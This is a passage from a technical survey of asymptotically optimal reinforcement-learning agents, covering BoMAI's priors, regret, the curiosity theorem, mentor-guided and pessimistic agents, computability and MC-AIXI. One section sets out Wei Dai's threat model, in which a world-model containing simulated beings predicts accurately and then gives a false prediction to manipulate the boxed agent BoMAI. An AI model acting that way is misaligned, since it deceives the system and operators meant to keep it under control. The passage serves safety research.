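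The proof guarantees far less than this example suggests, because its limit on the mentor's work has the prior weight of the true environment in the denominator. That weight now includes the factor 0.999^1,000,000, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a low β makes BoMAI take longer to become intelligent.

### Speed priors and the single best model

Priors that penalise slow programs predate BoMAI. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the "speed prior" in 2002, and Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter published an improved version in 2016. Cohen explained in the thread that BoMAI needed a new prior because a speed prior gives infinite sequences a probability of zero, and therefore rules out the truth if the world goes on forever.

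For example, suppose we divide a program's weight by the number of steps it has taken so far. After 100,000 episodes of a million steps each, the true program's weight has been divided by 10¹¹. This divisor keeps growing as long as the program runs, so the weight tends to zero.

The factor of 10¹¹ does little harm to an agent that predicts with the whole mixture. By dominance, it adds only 25 nats to the upper bound on the agent's total prediction loss. That is 0.00025 nats per episode, and the average keeps falling as the number of episodes grows. A speed prior can therefore still predict well, which Cohen called surprising.

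BoMAI plans with only the most probable model, so it needs a reason to settle on a good one. With an ordinary prior, there is a simple reason. Let w be the truth's prior weight and v that of a rival. For the rival to overtake the truth, the evidence has to favour it by a factor of w/v. By the gambler's argument, the chance that this ever happens is at most v/w. The weights of all the rivals sum to at most 1, so the expected number that ever lead the truth is at most

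1/w.

With w = 0.001, that is at most 1,000 rival models. If the true model's weight shrinks towards zero, the limit grows without bound, and new false models might keep becoming the most probable. The mixture would average over them, but an agent like BoMAI would act on each in turn. As far as Cohen could tell, a speed prior and a maximum a posteriori learner work separately but not together.

The per-episode limit solves this problem because the penalty applies only once, so the true model's prior weight may be tiny but never shrinks. Cohen and colleagues say their speed prior is the first with a grain of truth on infinite sequences.

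### Worlds that outgrow every limit

The May 2019 class leaves out any world that needs ever more computation per episode. Suppose the operator keeps a growing archive and in each episode asks about a random earlier record. A Turing machine moves along its tape one cell at a time, so finding the record takes more steps on average as the archive grows.

For simplicity, suppose episode i takes i steps and there is no slack. A model limited to 1,000 steps per episode, with unused steps carrying over, can run for 1,999 episodes before it halts. Doubling the limit only roughly doubles the number of episodes. The true environment is therefore not in the class, and the human-level theorem doesn't apply.

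BoMAI might still predict much of what happens. Copies of the true machine with different limits make the same predictions until they halt. BoMAI would use the copy with the lowest limit, because it has the highest prior weight, but that copy is also the next to halt. In every second episode, BoMAI would plan with a model that runs out of steps before the episode ends.

This would also happen without an archive if the part of the outside world that affects the operator kept growing, because the May 2019 limit also covers computation between episodes.

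### Limiting memory instead of time

In February 2020, Cohen added a note to the thread saying that the prior over world-models was now "totally different, and much better". The new version limits memory during an episode, doesn't limit time, and doesn't use the drug.

Cohen and colleagues describe a Turing machine with two work tapes, one limited to ℓ cells and the other unlimited. During an episode, the machine can't move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes, it can use both tapes for as long as it likes, but it can't produce observations or rewards. The prior now includes the factor β^space, where

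space = ℓ + log₂(number of internal states).

The states count because doubling their number has the same effect as adding one cell of memory. As before, the penalty applies only once.

This design favours models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Nothing outside affects the room while the door is closed, so a model can leave the outside world on the unlimited tape and simulate outside events later. A model that simulates the outside world during the episode needs space for it on the short tape.

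The safety theorem assumes that an accurate model always needs more memory if it includes a way for the agent's actions to affect its rewards through the outside world. For preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten standard reinforcement learning tasks and, for each, took the smallest neural network among the agents with above-median scores. The widest layer had 8 to 24 units on the three simplest tasks, and 400 and 1,600 units on the two most complex. This shows that larger environments tend to need larger networks. It doesn't test whether adding an outside world to the same room takes more memory, which they name as a next step.

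The change also brings back the worlds that outgrew every time limit. Before an episode starts, the machine can draw random bits, work out a response to every possible sequence of actions, and copy the results onto the short tape. With two actions and ten steps, it has to store

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 responses.

This number is the same in every episode. The new class therefore includes the operator with the archive and any other world whose responses a program can always compute in finite time. That makes it about as broad as the set of all computable functions, which Cohen and colleagues give as an example of a large enough class.

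The table of responses would be far too large for the real BoMAI, whose actions are texts. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters. The theorem still holds because the table is finite, but a world that needed such a table would have an extremely small prior weight.

### The lookup-table objection

Several commenters in the 2019 thread asked what BoMAI would do before the limit. Paul Christiano objected to the first version of the prior, which measured a machine's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that could print its description, ignoring that program's running time.

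Christiano supposed that the true physics takes at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode. With β = 0.999, the penalty is about 10¹² nats. A rival model could avoid nearly all of this penalty by storing a table of correct predictions for the first N episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations. The table would be enormous, but a short program could print it by simulating the physics and recording the results. This program would need only a few more bits than one describing the physics directly, plus enough bits to specify N.

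The speed penalty would therefore have no effect until N was so large that it took about a trillion bits to specify. Programs of that length can print some numbers that are too large to write down by ordinary means. Cohen accepted the objection and admitted not having noticed how bad the problem was at finite times.

The May 2019 prior instead penalizes a machine for its number of internal states, so large tables get a large penalty. Suppose each table entry takes one state, and the penalty for a machine with S states is about S × ln S nats. Then the penalty for 41 billion entries is about 10¹² nats, which is as much as the table is meant to save. With two actions and ten steps per episode, a table for three episodes has about 2 billion entries and one for four episodes has over 2 trillion, so the table would help for only three episodes.

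### Simulating quantum physics

Wei Dai raised a second objection: the real world follows quantum physics, which can be very slow to simulate on an ordinary computer. Cohen first thought that simulating it might only square the number of steps, turning 100 into 10,000. Dai replied with sources that describe the increase as exponential. Cohen pointed out that even an exponential number of steps is finite, so the theorems still hold.

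However, the delay would be far too long in practice. Describing the quantum state of 100 two-state particles takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰, and a room with a person in it contains vastly more particles. If an episode took 10³⁰ steps, the penalty with β = 0.999 would be about 10²⁷ nats. The earlier rival, which loses 0.01 nats per episode, would stay ahead for about 10²⁹ episodes, or about 10²⁵ years at one episode per hour.

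Cohen agreed that this was bad and suggested raising β to reduce the penalty on slow models. Dai replied that speed would then hardly matter compared with program length. Lowering the penalty for 10³⁰ steps to 1,000 nats would mean a penalty of only 10⁻²⁷ nats per step. A dangerous model that took a trillion extra steps per episode would be penalized only 10⁻¹⁵ nats more, so it would be favored if its program were even one bit shorter.

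Dai suggested that a dangerous model could be a short program that simulates a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could discover efficient ways to predict the operator, make good predictions for a long time, and then make a false one to manipulate BoMAI. Cohen answered that a model using the same prediction method without simulating the beings would be faster. Dai thought it might also be longer, since specifying the beings could take fewer bits than specifying the method they would invent.

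They didn't settle this. Christiano noted that the theorem allows such beings to cause trouble any finite number of times, because their model loses probability with each false prediction. Cohen argued that planning with a single model helps BoMAI. In a mixture, many such models could together hold a dangerous share of the agent's beliefs even if none were the most probable, but to affect BoMAI's plans, one of them has to be the most probable. For the first version of the prior, Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate at some point at about one in five.

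The 2020 prior largely removes the part of the objection that concerns slowness, because it penalizes only memory use. A computer can simulate a quantum system by adding up the contributions of its possible histories one at a time, which takes exponential time but only a modest amount of memory. The true physics would therefore no longer start with such a low prior weight, although the agent would be no easier to run.

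### Good approximations along the way

Christiano also asked why anyone with a perfect model of physics and unlimited computation would need BoMAI, when they could simulate a human and give the simulation a long time to think. Cohen answered that BoMAI would start with much rougher models and could be useful long before it had a perfect one, because people reach human-level performance with very rough models of each other.

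The earlier comparison shows how this could work if two more models lie between the rival and the truth. The figures are again for β = 0.999 and four equally simple machines.

| Steps per episode | Accuracy lost per episode (nats) | When the model leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Up to episode 1,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | Episodes 1,800 to 22,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | Episodes 22,500 to 900,000 |
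| 1,000,000 | 0 | From episode 900,000 |

The true model now takes nine times as long to rank first, because the competing model predicts better. But the delay matters less, because the third model might give a probability of 52% to something that happens half the time, which is good enough for many purposes.

Cohen suggested that theorems like BoMAI's could apply to these intermediate stages, but called the reasoning "shady". For an agent whose models can take only k steps, the best approximation possible in k steps would take the place of the truth. The agent would reach its limit much sooner, though the limit would be lower. Cohen thought the agent should be intelligent for practical purposes once k exceeded the computation of a human brain.

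The existing proofs don't apply to models that are only approximations. The gambler's argument works because the true probabilities cancel out. An approximation's probabilities don't cancel, so even the best approximation could lose its posterior weight. Which approximation is best may also depend on what the agent does, since one model can predict the mentor's episodes well and another the agent's own.

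Even if the agent settled on one approximation, its errors would be permanent. If the agent misjudged the value of each plan by up to 0.5 out of 10, it could earn 1 less than the mentor in every episode.

### Raising the computation step by step

If β is very small, the leading model may only copy random bits to its output. Cohen regarded this as useless but not dangerous, and proposed starting with a low β and raising it toward the useful range. Dai asked how anyone would know where that range ended. If BoMAI became dangerous at a β only slightly higher than the one that made it useful, the operators could easily raise β too far.

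Cohen then proposed keeping β low and setting a minimum number of steps per episode. The operators would first let BoMAI collect enough observations for human-level performance to be plausible. They would then exclude every model that used fewer steps than the minimum, and raise the minimum each episode until BoMAI performed at human level.

A fast model could meet the minimum by idling, but it would lose its advantage in the prior. Suppose the minimum starts at one step and rises by 5% per episode. After 283 episodes it is about 992,000 steps, so the true model, which takes 1,000,000, takes only about 8,000 more than an idling rival. With β = 0.999, the remaining difference in the prior is about 8 nats, which 800 earlier episodes of observation would have made up. Without the minimum, the true model would have needed 100,000 episodes to make up the difference.

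The proposal depends on dangerous models being slower than equally good safe ones by at least some constant factor. If a dangerous model needs 1,100,000 steps, its penalty relative to the true model is still about 100 nats when the minimum is 992,000. Two episodes later, the minimum is about 1,094,000 and the penalty is only 6 nats. The next increase removes it. The operators would have to recognise human-level performance and stop within those few episodes.

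## What can an asymptotically optimal agent lose on the way?

An agent that walks into a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore the traps, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In the earlier bandit with a safe arm and 100 others, Thompson sampling tries the others first, for a whole round each. Under the agent's own prior and a discount of 0.9, this plan has a value of about 0.01 at the start, because the first arm it tries has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the right one. Always pulling the safe arm has a value of 0.99. Leike and colleagues also compare total rewards over 100 steps, where the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1 and a Thompson sampler loses about 50, even if it leaves each bad arm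 after one pull.

### Regret and recoverability

Regret measures an agent's total loss since the start. After m steps, it is the highest expected total undiscounted reward that any policy could have earned in those steps, minus the agent's own expected total. If regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than m), the average loss per step goes to zero.

Traps make sublinear regret impossible in general. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which. If it picks the left door with probability p, its regret after a million steps is about p million in one environment and (1 − p) million in the other, so in at least one environment it is half a million or more. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that traps rule out sublinear regret even for a finite class of environments.

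Leike and colleagues therefore assume recoverability. An environment is recoverable if the optimal value from step t onwards is, on average, nearly the same for an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until then as for one that has followed the optimal policy from the start. The difference must go to zero as t grows.

Bandits are recoverable because past pulls don't affect later rewards. In other environments, recoverability can depend on the discounting. Suppose the worst mistake takes ten steps without reward to undo. With a discount of 0.9, those ten steps carry 65% of the remaining weight at every time step, so the environment is not recoverable. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, they carry only about 0.5% at step one million, and this share shrinks toward zero, so the environment is recoverable.

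In a recoverable environment, any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. To see why, compare the agent with any rival policy. At a late step, the two have nearly the same optimal value ahead of them on average. The agent obtains nearly all of it and the rival can't obtain more, so the rival's discounted advantage from then on is at most some small ε. If this holds from step t₀ onwards, then

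regret after m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at step m with tolerance ε. For a bandit with a discount of 0.9, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the regret after a million steps is at most about 20,000, or 2% of the largest possible total. The theorem doesn't say how large t₀ is.

The converse is false, because an agent can have low regret without being optimal in mean. The agent that pulls the wrong arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not optimal in mean, but it makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, and its regret over those steps is less than 7.

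Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. Suppose it can earn either 0.6 per step forever, or 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second plan has a discounted average reward of about 0.65 per step, so the agent chooses it. After a million steps, it has earned 10 instead of 600,000.

### The curiosity theorem

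Avoiding traps by luck is not an option for a strongly optimal agent, according to a theorem by Cohen and colleagues. It uses these definitions:

- A context is a set of histories, such as those in which the agent is standing at the edge of a cliff. The theorem uses contexts that a program can recognise.
- An event is a set of infinite histories, such as those in which the agent falls at some point.
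- An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable context keeps recurring from which a fixed computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

The theorem also requires the No Heaven assumption, under which the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. Individual rewards may equal 1 infinitely often, but near-maximal rewards can't fill almost the whole effective horizon.

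Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

The proof shows that a strongly optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent keeps returning to the edge of the cliff but only ever steps forward five times. A second environment is identical until the sixth step forward, then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, and the agent sees the same history in both, so it behaves the same way. But in the second environment, stepping forward is worth 1 every time the agent stands at the edge, while the value the agent actually achieves stays a fixed distance below 1. The agent is therefore not strongly optimal.

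The same argument extends to longer plans. The agent takes the first step of any plan infinitely often, so it has infinitely many chances to take the second. In another environment, that second step could earn a reward of 1 forever, so the agent must take it infinitely often too, and so on to the end of the plan.

If each attempt at the plan has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that 1,000 separate attempts all fail is at most about 0.004%. With infinitely many attempts, it is zero.

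### If the event is the agent's destruction

The agent will then either be destroyed or become incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to destroy itself. They leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. Being destroyed could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

Calling an agent "incapacitated" because it can no longer reach any destructive state is an interpretation. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that could never destroy itself, but they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, this would mean a huge loss of capacity. That is plausible if the agent has many ways to come to harm, but a locked gate at the edge of a cliff can also make a fall inaccessible without much loss of capacity. The theorem doesn't establish which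 outcome to expect, or when.

The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent already earning nearly the maximum reward of 1 has little to gain from exploring. Designers could stop an agent exploring by giving it maximal rewards forever, but Cohen and colleagues say this would basically freeze its policy. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without the assumption.

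AIXI can avoid this fate because it may stop exploring. In one example, an action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else never gives any reward. The agent assigns "never" a prior probability of 1/2. With a discount of 0.9, an early test is worth making. But if a test at step 100 fails, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and another test is worth less than 0.46, compared with 1/2 for the first action. One author recalls wondering as a child whether they could fly by jumping from high enough. By not testing this, the child accepted a possible missed opportunity, as does an agent that stops exploring.

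### The theorem for weakly optimal agents

Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, about events accessible at a positive share of steps. Their proof reuses the argument about longer plans, but that argument can fail here because a weakly optimal agent may begin a plan too rarely for its later steps to matter.

Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.95, "down" gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. An agent tries "down" with probability 1/t at step t and always follows it with "up". If it ever sees any other reward, it switches permanently to Inq. Even if two "downs" in a row would unlock a reward of 1 forever, that plan would be worth at most 0.9, less than always playing "up", so the agent is right not to start it. After one "down", a second would be worth taking, but the share of steps at which the agent has just played "down" shrinks to zero. The agent is therefore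 weakly optimal even though it never plays "down" twice in a row, which it could do at any time.

The theorem does hold if the effective horizon grows without bound, because a delay of any fixed number of steps then costs almost nothing.

### Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues respond with Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It resembles BoMAI but has no episodes, and it plans with the whole Bayes mixture. Like Inq, it considers expeditions of every length, except that the mentor would control them. It hands over the next action for the sake of a given m-step expedition with probability

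1/(m²(m+1)) × min{1, η × expected information gain / m}.

The information gain covers both the environment and the mentor's policy. The agent in the earlier example stayed put because it was 95% sure that leaving would be ruinous. If Mentee had these beliefs, knew that its mentor always leaves, and used η = 1, it would hand control to the mentor with a probability of at least 14% at each step.

With probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value is at least the mentor's in the limit. The proofs again use the information budget, along with BoMAI's assumptions about the priors and Inq's bounded horizon.

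Mentee is as safe as its mentor only when it explores. When it acts on its own plan, it can still walk into a trap if its model generalises badly. Its theorem, like BoMAI's, would still hold after such a mistake.

A human could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the human can recognise the danger. But a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent starts the sequence.

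### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

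They compared Mentee with Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself. The learning agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. These agents planned six steps ahead with a discount of 0.99 and sampled 1,200 possible futures per decision. For each cell, Mentee also considered 15 possible mentor policies, each of which picks randomly from some set of directions.

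Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than any other agent, including its mentor. It deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

This shows that an approximation of Mentee can make good use of a weak mentor. It is less informative about which exploration method is best, because only Mentee had someone who knew where the traps were. The comparison also left out AIXI, which might have avoided the traps by staying where it was.

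### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter also designed their agent to be cautious about its own plans. At each step, it ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds β. It scores each plan by the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and follows the plan with the highest score. It defers to its mentor if every plan scores 0, or if the mentor might do sufficiently better.

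This caution can prevent an accident that has never happened, even if the designers can't describe it. Suppose the accident is a chemical leak. One model in the class is identical to the true environment until the first leak, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Before a leak, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The discarded models hold less than 1 − β of the agent's belief, so the leak model is among the top models whenever its weight is above 1 − β. Any action that would cause the leak then scores 0, and the agent picks another action or defers.

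By the gambler's argument, the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far, and the leak model's weight falls only with it. The chance that the agent ever causes the first leak is therefore at most

(1 − β) / (prior weight of the leak model).

If that prior weight is one in a million and β is 0.99999999, the chance is at most 1%. The mentor could still cause a leak. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor control the agent at first could raise the relevant weights, so β wouldn't have to be so close to 1.

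The class must contain the leak model, so Cohen and Hutter include every world-model up to a certain computational complexity. The same argument applies to desirable events. If no one has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cure it, unless its mentor takes the decisive action.

A pessimistic agent doesn't simply copy its mentor, however. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2, the agent ends up with heads on more than half of all steps, whatever the value of β.

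### Asking for help, with rates

The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent don't bound how long learning takes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell obtain rates in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) by assuming more about the world. The agent sees a state at each step and can ask a mentor what to do. Each action it takes has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the probability of surviving to the end.

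The main assumption is local generalisation. If the agent takes the action the mentor would take in a similar state, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from its chance under the right action by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states.

This is not enough by itself. Suppose the states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the line is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has up to a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, with no pattern across sections. An agent that asks for help in only 100 sections has to guess in the rest. Over a million steps, it makes about half a million wrong choices, and its chance of survival is less than 1 in 200,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. In general, if the share of steps at which an agent asks for help goes to zero as the number of steps grows, its worst-case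 chance of catastrophe approaches 1.

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some of these classes, they also assume that the states are not too concentrated. Their agent predicts what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction only if the mentor has already taken that action in a state within a threshold distance of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

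Their paper left open whether such an agent could earn high reward too when mistakes are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that it can, with regret measured against the mentor's own path. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers for a one-dimensional state and a million steps are as follows:

1. The threshold distance is 0.001.
2. The agent wrongly predicts the mentor's action about 32 times without asking.
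3. Each of these mistakes adds at most about 0.001 to the chance that the agent ends up on a worse path than the mentor, so together they add 0.032.
4. A worse path can cost up to a million steps of reward, so the regret is at most about 32,000.

The agent also asks for help about 32,000 times. With n dimensions and T steps, both numbers grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten dimensions, the bound on lost reward after a million steps is 53% of the largest possible reward, and reaching 10% would take about 10²² steps. The authors call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm needs to observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly.

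### What each result assumes

Kosoy's delegative agent, which also asks an advisor for help, achieves sublinear regret when there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. According to the 2025 paper, the agent can approach the best possible reward even if the advisor is suboptimal, as long as it takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

| Agent | Environment | Mentor | Guarantee | Gives a rate? |
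|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, if optimal in mean | In a countable class; mistakes recoverable | None | Sublinear regret against the best policy | No |
| Mentee | Computable | Policy in a countable class | At least the mentor's value from the history reached | No |
| Pessimistic agent | In a countable class; rewards always above some positive level | Policy in a countable class | Same as Mentee, plus a limit on the chance of causing a new event | No |
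| Delegative agent | Finitely many candidates with finitely many states | Always safe, sometimes optimal | Sublinear regret against the best policy | Yes |
| Agent that asks in unfamiliar states | Fully visible states; local generalisation | Policy in a known, learnable class | Sublinear regret against the mentor's own path | Yes |

The agents that can learn the broadest classes of environments have the weakest protection against traps. Mentee can learn environments that never return to the same state and that it observes only in part, but its theorem does not count the losses it has already suffered. The guarantee for the agent that asks in unfamiliar states does count those losses. However, that agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses rewards, so it has no way to discover that another action would yield more reward.

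*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies the case where no mentor is available and the agent can only follow a fixed policy or do nothing. The agent achieves sublinear regret if its inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help, and sublinear regret is again impossible.

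## Can any of these agents be computed or approximated?

No program can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, because an environment can run the same program and reward whatever action the agent is unlikely to take. Agents with this guarantee are therefore incomputable, though some are closer to computable than others. Practical versions use small model classes and plan only a few steps ahead.

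### How an environment can outsmart a program

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use this idea to prove that AIXI is incomputable. If AIXI's policy were computable, some computable environment would give reward 0 while the agent follows that policy, and reward 1 forever once it deviates. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect no reward from following its policy. But the environment would keep at least its prior weight w, so AIXI would always expect at least w from deviating. AIXI would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

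The same environment defeats every computable deterministic policy. The agent earns 0 forever, although a single deviation from its policy would earn it 1 per step from then on.

A computable agent can't become asymptotically optimal by randomizing its actions. Suppose there are two actions, and at each step the environment calculates the agent's probability of taking each one to within 0.01. It then gives reward 1 for the action with the lower estimate and 0 for the other. The agent's expected reward is at most 0.51 per step, while another policy could earn 1 every time. The gap is at least 0.49 at every step, so the agent fails all four definitions of asymptotic optimality.

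A mentor who always took the less likely action would also earn a reward of 1 per step here. A computable agent could match this mentor only by continuing to hand over control.

A computable agent can still be optimal in a smaller class if the class excludes the environment that runs the agent's own program. For example, BoMAI's limit on computation per episode excludes environments that need more and more computation as they go on.

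### Guesses that eventually settle

Some incomputable quantities, like the reflective oracle described earlier, are still limit computable, which means that a program can make guesses that converge to them but can't tell when a guess is final. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by starting with "no", running the other program, and switching to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once, but while it is still "no", there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

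Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it. The universal mixture's predictions meet this standard. A program can run all the models in parallel and keep adding to its estimate of a history's probability as they produce output. A prediction is the ratio of two such estimates. This ratio may rise and fall, but it converges.

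A computation of AIXI's action may never settle on an answer, for two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, which one has the higher estimate can keep changing. Second, the original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that never end, and some programs in AIXI's class stop producing output. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, then zero reward forever, and the original definition makes the agent choose it. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal Turing machines, this version of AIXI is not limit computable.

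They solve the second problem by counting all rewards, including those in futures that end, and the first by accepting a nearly optimal policy. For example, an agent could keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than 0.001. Once the estimates have nearly converged, the agent can switch only finitely often. With a discount of 0.9, its losses at successive steps add up to at most

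0.001 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01.

This version of AIXI is limit computable, but it can still get stuck on a false belief. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, therefore look for a limit-computable agent that is asymptotically optimal. They don't know whether BayesExp is limit computable, but expect that it isn't, because it follows exactly optimal plans. Leike and Hutter replace these plans with nearly optimal ones and prove that the resulting agent is both limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal.

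The plan for each burst of exploration may now fall short of the most informative one by half the threshold. A burst may therefore gain only half as much information as before, so the limit on the number of bursts doubles. In the earlier example with eight models, the limit on the share of the first trillion steps spent exploring rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

Both papers predate the general version of Thompson sampling, but their results imply that its posterior weights are limit computable, and so is a nearly optimal policy for each model. If a Thompson sampling agent follows these policies instead of exactly optimal ones, its action probabilities are limit computable too.

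| Agent | Exact version | Nearly optimal version |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for one known computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Not computable; original infinite-horizon version not limit computable for some machines | Limit computable |
| Information-seeking agent with a finite horizon | Limit computable with the help of a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| BayesExp | Unknown | Limit computable and weakly optimal |
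| Thompson sampling | Not covered by the 2015 papers | Limit computable |

Even a limit-computable agent can't be run with its guarantee intact, because it has to act at every step and can't wait for its guesses to settle. If it acts on its latest guess after a million computing steps, or after any other number that a program can work out in advance, it is a computable agent, and its guarantee fails in some environment.

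### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t computing steps per action. It runs all these programs and follows the one with the highest provable lower bound on its value, as Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*.

Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own policy's value in AIXI's mixture. AIXItl considers a program only if it can find a proof, within a fixed length, that the program never overestimates this value. It then follows the program with the highest estimate, so it would choose a program worth 0.5 with an estimate of 0.4 over one worth 0.8 whose highest provable estimate is 0.3.

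AIXItl is optimal in the sense that no program within its time and length limits has a higher provable value. It is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because no computable agent can be. The values come from AIXI's mixture, so AIXItl can have the same false beliefs as AIXI.

Each action takes roughly 2^l × t steps. With l = 100, the agent must run about 10³⁰ programs per action, even though 100 bits is only about 12 characters of text. Veness and colleagues say that such algorithms are generally not practical.

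### A smaller mixture and a partial search

Veness and colleagues built the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI. It replaces the universal mixture with context-tree weighting, which predicts each bit of the history from the D bits before it. Each model is a tree that determines how many of the preceding bits matter in each situation. For each situation, the model estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 as

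(number of ones so far + 1/2) / (number of bits so far + 1).

If D is 1, there are two models, one that ignores the previous bit and one that uses it, each with a prior weight of 1/2. Suppose the history starts with 0 and continues 1, 0, 1, 0. The first model gives these four bits a probability of 0.023 and the second gives them 0.141, so the second model gets 86% of the weight. It predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.83, and the mixture's probability is 0.79.

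The number of trees grows extremely fast with the maximum depth D. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of up to 5, and the experiments used depths of up to 96. But the trees share most of their parts, so the algorithm can average over all of them exactly, and the work per bit grows only in proportion to D. Smaller trees get more prior weight, much as short programs do in AIXI.

For planning, MC-AIXI uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures. In one task, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, with four possible actions and 16 possible observations at each step. An exact search eight steps ahead would have to consider 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, sequences of actions and observations. MC-AIXI simulated 500 futures per decision, concentrating on actions that had done well in earlier simulations or that it had rarely tried. As the number of simulations grows, its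 estimates converge to the exact values for the chosen number of steps.

The agent came close to optimal play on eight small tasks, including these four:

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger (listen for a tiger, then choose a door) | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
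| Poker with three cards | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 |

MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, did at least as well as two earlier learning programs on every task where Veness and colleagues compared them. In a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, where the agent could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

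MC-AIXI has a much narrower theoretical guarantee than the agents in earlier sections. Hutter's self-optimising theorem suggests that its average reward approaches the optimum as its lifetime grows, in environments that depend only on a fixed number of recent steps, never change their rules and let the agent recover from any mistake. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not fully rigorous, because the theorem covers countable classes of environments, while the probabilities in their trees vary continuously and so make the class uncountable.

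The model class excludes many computable environments, including the earlier one about prime step numbers, because a fixed number of recent bits can't store an ever-growing step number.

The short planning horizon also interferes with exploration, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead doesn't account for most of the later benefit of new information. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions that became rarer over time. In the cheese maze, their schedule would produce only about 10,000 random actions even if the agent ran forever, so the agent could miss an opportunity that appeared later.

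### Comparing the agents in a maze

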